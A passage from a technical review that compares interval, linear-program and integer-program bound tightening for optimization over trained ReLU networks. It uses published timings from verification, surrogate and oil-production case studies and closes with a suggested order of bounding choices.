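| Integer programs | 1,126 | 6 | 1,132 | 1,143 | 1,183 | 100 |

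Integer programs break even with plain linear programs at (1,126 − 9)/(423 − 6), or about 2.7, questions, so they take less total time from the third question on. They take less total time than linear programs on the stronger encoding from the fourth question on. By the tenth, they are more than twice as fast as any alternative.

α-CROWN, which ran for a fixed 20 iterations, is worse than plain linear programs in both columns, so no number of questions would justify it here.

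Bounding with integer programs can also settle some verification questions along the way. The final state variables are among the quantities bounded, so the bounding run gives the exact minimum and maximum of each. Sosnin and Tsay point out that the box formed by these values may already be enough to certify that the controller is safe. Computing the box's eight sides with LP bounds and separate solves, at 423 seconds each, would take about 3,400 seconds, three times as long as the whole exact bounding run.

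These averages probably make loose bounds look better than they are. Sosnin and Tsay averaged solve times only over the problems that Gurobi finished with every bounding method, which leaves out the hardest ones. With LP bounds, 14 problems reached the one-hour limit. If we count each as 3,600 seconds and assume the other 86 took 423 seconds on average, the mean solve time rises to 868 seconds. The break-even number then falls to about 1.3, so computing bounds with integer programs would save time overall from the second question on, provided the average solve time with those bounds stays small over all 100 problems.

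### Shallow networks and harder surroundings

The wide controllers have only one hidden layer per step, so the unrolled network has four hidden layers instead of 24. Gurobi solved all 100 problems with every set of bounds, and the solve times were much closer together: 63 seconds with interval bounds, 44 with linear programs and 8 with integer programs. Exact bounding still took 431 seconds. Working through the totals gives the fastest method for each number of questions:

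| Bounds | Deep controllers | Wide controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | – | 1 |
| Linear programs, two groups per neuron | – | 2 to 6 |
| Linear programs, four groups per neuron | 1 to 3 | 7 to 18 |
| Integer programs | 4 or more | 19 or more |

The exact thresholds for the wide controllers mean little, because the totals there often differ by only a second or two.

Sosnin and Tsay's second task was to find the largest difference between a network and the controller it imitates. The controller chooses each action by solving an optimization problem, which the integer program must also encode. Tighter bounds on the neurons do not help with that part of the program.

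For the deep networks, this made bounding more worthwhile. The task covers a single time step, so exact bounds took only 5.5 seconds to compute, compared with 0.7 for linear programming (LP) bounds. The main problem took 885 seconds with exact bounds and 1,081 with LP bounds, so about five more seconds of bounding saved more than three minutes.

For the wide networks, exact bounds did not reduce solve time. The solver averaged 1,820 seconds with bounds from integer programs and 1,795 seconds with bounds from linear programs, and these averages include at most 19 of the 100 problems. α-CROWN's bounds had the same average output width as the linear programs' bounds, 30.35, but the solver took 2,729 seconds with them. Because the output widths are equal, much of this 50% difference in solve time is probably due to chance. A break-even number divides by S1 − S2, so it is unreliable when the two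 solve times are close.

### The rule of thumb from digit classifiers

Badilla and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. They trained 96 digit classifiers with four architectures, including one with two hidden layers of 800 neurons and one with ten of 100. They trained every network with an L1 or L2 penalty, then set its smallest weights to zero. For each network, they computed bounds with linear programs and with integer programs, allowing up to an hour per bound.

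In the worst case, on a ten-layer network, a linear program (LP) gave a bound twice as large as the integer program's, but most LP bounds were far closer. The LPs were also much faster to solve, and their running time depended less on how strongly the network had been regularized or pruned.

Badilla and colleagues then took one network of each shape and ten images, one per digit, and searched for misclassified images that differed from the originals by at most 0.18 per pixel. The solver proved optimality on the most problems when it used bounds from integer programs. But when they counted problems solved to within 1% of the optimum, bounds from linear programs did better overall, and beat the tighter bounds on the networks with two layers of 800 neurons. Bounds from integer programs were best on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues suggest linear programs as a rule of thumb.

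The third method Badilla and colleagues tested is the crude rule that gives ±7.5 for p, q and r in the example network. It multiplies the largest row sum of absolute weights in a layer by the largest output bound of the previous layer, then adds the largest bias. On shallow networks it did as well as the other methods. They did not test interval arithmetic itself, which is tighter and takes almost no time, so their result is no reason to use the crude rule.

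They also gave every verification problem a full hour, however long the bounds had taken. They did this deliberately, because how much of the bounding time B to count depends on the number of times N that someone solves the model. The comparison therefore measures only the solving time S. Counting B would strengthen the case for linear programs when N is small, and would call into question the advantage of integer programs on deep networks. At an hour per bound, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons could in principle need 2,000 hours to compute its bounds.

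### How the best method changes with size

Grimstad and Andersson did include bounding time in their totals. In each of their test problems, the solver minimizes one network's output while a second network's output must equal a given number. Both networks approximate quadratic functions and are larger for problems with more variables. The table gives the average total time over five problems, with bounding and solving together limited to 600 seconds. When integer programs were used for bounding, each bound had a one-second limit.

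| Variables | Hidden neurons | Intervals (s) | Linear programs (s) | Integer programs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.094 | 0.128 | 0.416 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 4.01 |
| 4 | 140 | 3.58 | 1.73 | 8.93 |
| 5 | 220 | 204 (4 solved) | 144 (4 solved) | 109 |
| 6 | 320 | 433 (2 solved) | 393 (2 solved) | 274 |

Interval bounds perform best on the three smallest sizes, linear programs on the fourth, and integer programs on the two largest. The networks for five and six variables have three hidden layers and the others have two, so the effects of size and depth cannot be separated from this table.

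The fastest method also depends on how many questions reuse the same bounds. With three variables, linear programs take less total time than intervals from the second question on. With four variables, integer programs would need 38 questions to take less total time than linear programs, because they take 7.4 seconds longer to compute the bounds and save only 0.2 seconds per solve. With five variables, integer programs are faster from the first question, almost entirely because the solve time with LP bounds rises from 1.4 to 142 seconds.

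A stronger method can also use up the time available for solving. On problems with six variables, Grimstad and Andersson tried integer programs that include the whole network instead of only the layers up to the neuron. Bounding took 473 of the 600 seconds, and Gurobi finished only three of the five problems. The bounds were also looser, because one second was often not enough to solve the larger programs.

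### The oil production case

Grimstad and Andersson's oil production problem has ten embedded networks and 536 binary variables. They solved it once with shallow networks (two hidden layers) and once with deep ones (four or five). Each version has 520 hidden neurons. They limited the main solve to one hour.

| Networks | Bounds | Bounding (s) | Solving (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Linear programs | 1.3 | 3,600 | gap of 4.7% |
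| Shallow | Integer programs, layers up to the neuron | 19 | 2,383 | optimal |
| Shallow | Integer programs, whole network | 613 | 20 | optimal |
| Deep | Linear programs | 1.4 | 3,600 | no solution found |
| Deep | Integer programs, layers up to the neuron | 220 | 3,600 | no solution found |
| Deep | Integer programs, whole network, 60 s limit | 3,543 | 57 | optimal |
| Deep | Integer programs, whole network, no limit | 10,161 | 5 | optimal |

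For both versions, computing bounds with integer programs over the whole network is worthwhile even if there is only one question to answer. These programs can use the fixed pressure at the end of each riser. In the shallow case, ten minutes of bounding cut the solving time by more than half an hour.

Removing the 60-second limit adds 6,618 seconds of bounding and saves 52 seconds per solve, so it saves time overall only if there are at least 128 questions to solve. The limit barely loosened the bounds. For the deep riser networks, the average distance between lower and upper bounds was 0.68 with the limit and 0.66 without it.

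A planner who solves the problem every few hours would reach 128 questions within weeks. But the bounds are valid only for the riser pressure assumed in the bounding problems. Grimstad and Andersson recommend reusing bounds after small adjustments, provided the bounds stay valid, but a new pressure would invalidate them. The bounds that ignore the output condition would remain valid, but they were not tight enough to solve the deep version.

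### Timings from 2026

Plate and colleagues' region-reduction paper reports how long the linear programs took, which their study of 1,080 networks does not. It uses LP-based OBBT as a baseline and gives bounding and solve times for each unaltered network, averaged over five training runs. The next table compares the default bounds of OMLT and Gurobi with LP bounds. The reactor converts carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide, and the gasifier processes biomass.

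| Network | Solving, default bounds (s) | LP bounding (s) | Solving, LP bounds (s) | LPs pay off from question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, 6 layers of 30 | 729 | 3.9 | 137 | 1 |
| Peaks function, 5 layers of 25 | 147 | 1.2 | 49 | 1 |
| Gasifier, 6 layers of 30, L1 penalty | 3.35 | 3.0 | 1.06 | 2 |
| Gasifier, 4 layers of 30, L1 penalty | 0.51 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 8 |
| Reactor, 4 layers of 30, L1 penalty | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.09 | never |

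A few seconds spent computing bounds saved minutes of solving on the networks trained without a penalty. On the easiest networks, computing bounds took longer than solving the whole problem. For the peaks, reactor and gasifier networks, computing bounds with linear programs reduced the total time for the first question whenever Gurobi could finish with default bounds but needed more than ten seconds, and didn't when Gurobi needed less than four seconds.

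The linear programs took only 13 seconds for the eight-layer gasifier networks without a penalty, which Gurobi could not solve with either set of bounds.

Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues (2026), in *DCEmbed*, report a case where bounding itself became too slow. They compare a big-M encoding tightened by OBBT with their own heuristic, which looks for good solutions without binary variables for the neurons. In one benchmark, the goal is to make as many of 800 water samples drinkable as possible with a limited supply of treatments. A classifier with four hidden layers of 32 neurons predicts whether each sample is drinkable, so the optimization model contains 800 copies of the classifier.

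Tightening all the copies takes 153,600 solves. Even with a limit of 0.1 seconds each, these can take up to 256 minutes, more than 85 times the three minutes allowed for the main problem. Sreekumar and colleagues did not count this time against the baseline. The tightened model still had about 89,000 binary variables for its neurons, out of a possible 102,400. Within three minutes, the solver made an average of 4.3 samples drinkable, compared with none for the encoding from Gurobi Machine Learning and 31.3 for the heuristic.

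Much of this bounding may have been avoidable. The copies have identical weights and differ only in their input ranges. Computing bounds once, over a box that contains all 800 ranges, would take 192 solves, or at most 19 seconds, and the bounds would be valid for every copy. They would be looser because the box is larger, but they could be computed in the time available.

In another of their benchmarks, which embeds up to 4,913 copies of a network with one hidden layer, OBBT had no consistent effect. With 2,744 copies, the solver found the best solution only without tightening, and with 3,375 copies it did so only with tightening. Interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds for one hidden layer when the inputs range over a box, so OBBT could improve the bounds only through other constraints on the inputs.

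### Why the recommendations differ

Depth accounts for much of the disagreement. In the unrolled deep controllers, LP bounds left a far larger relaxation gap than exact ones, and the exact bounds made solving 74 times as fast. In Badilla and colleagues' regularized classifiers, the LP bounds were at most twice the size of the tighter ones, so the integer programs could improve them only a little. Tighter bounds can speed up the solver only to the extent that the LP bounds are loose.

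The choice of B also depends on how many problems use the same bounds. Sosnin and Tsay check many directions with one set of bounds, which favors a large B. Someone who verifies a different image each time cannot spread the bounding time over many problems. The same reasoning applies to other one-off work on a network, such as pruning. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, Lastrucci and colleagues find that aggressive pruning can suit a large surrogate that is used repeatedly, while mild pruning or none may be better for a single optimization.

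Parallel hardware reduces B more than S, because branch and bound is harder to divide among machines. Ten machines can reduce the elapsed bounding time almost tenfold if each layer has enough neurons. If exact bounding for the deep controllers took 113 seconds instead of 1,126, it would beat every alternative on the first question. Zhao and colleagues had time to solve integer programs for a single verification problem because they used 512 processor threads. The advantage of parallel hardware disappears if total processor time matters rather than elapsed time.

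Separate machines can also work on separate questions. If bounding runs on one machine, the elapsed time with N machines is roughly B + S for any N, so the best choice is the same as for a single question.

Time limits per bound explain some of the rest. A limit of 60 seconds made almost no difference in the oil problem, and an hour per bound is hardly a limit. It is sensible to set the limit based on the total time available. With 60 unstable neurons, there are 120 bounds to compute. If four solves run at once and ten minutes are available, each solve can have 600·4/120 = 20 seconds. Many will finish early, which leaves more time for the others.

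### An order of choices

Nobody knows S before solving the problem, so the break-even formula cannot settle the matter in advance. It does suggest an order in which to try things:

1. Compute interval bounds, and stop there if the network has one hidden layer and its inputs fill a box, because these bounds are exact. With more layers, add CROWN, which took 1.35 seconds even on the unrolled deep controllers.
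2. Start the main solve with these bounds, and let it run for about as long as the linear programs would take. On an easy problem it finishes, and no further bounding is necessary. On a hard one, the attempt has at most doubled the time spent before the next try. If hundreds of questions will follow, skip this trial.
3. Solve linear programs for the neurons that are still unstable, layer by layer. For networks with a few hundred neurons this takes seconds, and it is the best default for any problem that the solver cannot finish in about ten seconds.
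4. Before using integer programs everywhere, try them on a handful of neurons in the last hidden layers. If the bounds hardly move, as in Badilla and colleagues' classifiers, more tightening is unlikely to help. If they shrink by half or more, run integer programs on all the unstable neurons, with a limit per solve that fits the total time available. A network that stays in use for many questions justifies a longer limit.
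5. When an output has to meet a fixed condition, consider including the whole network in the integer programs. This solved the deep oil problem when nothing else did, but the bounds hold only under that condition.
6. If the solver still fails, change the problem instead of tightening further. A smaller input domain makes the bounds narrower at once. For a surrogate, retraining with an L1 penalty may do more than any bounding method, since it reduced the six-layer reactor problem from 729 seconds to 0.24 with default bounds, while the mean error on test data doubled from 0.0004 to 0.0008. Someone who needs only a good solution, with no proof that it is the best, can use a heuristic such as DCEmbed.
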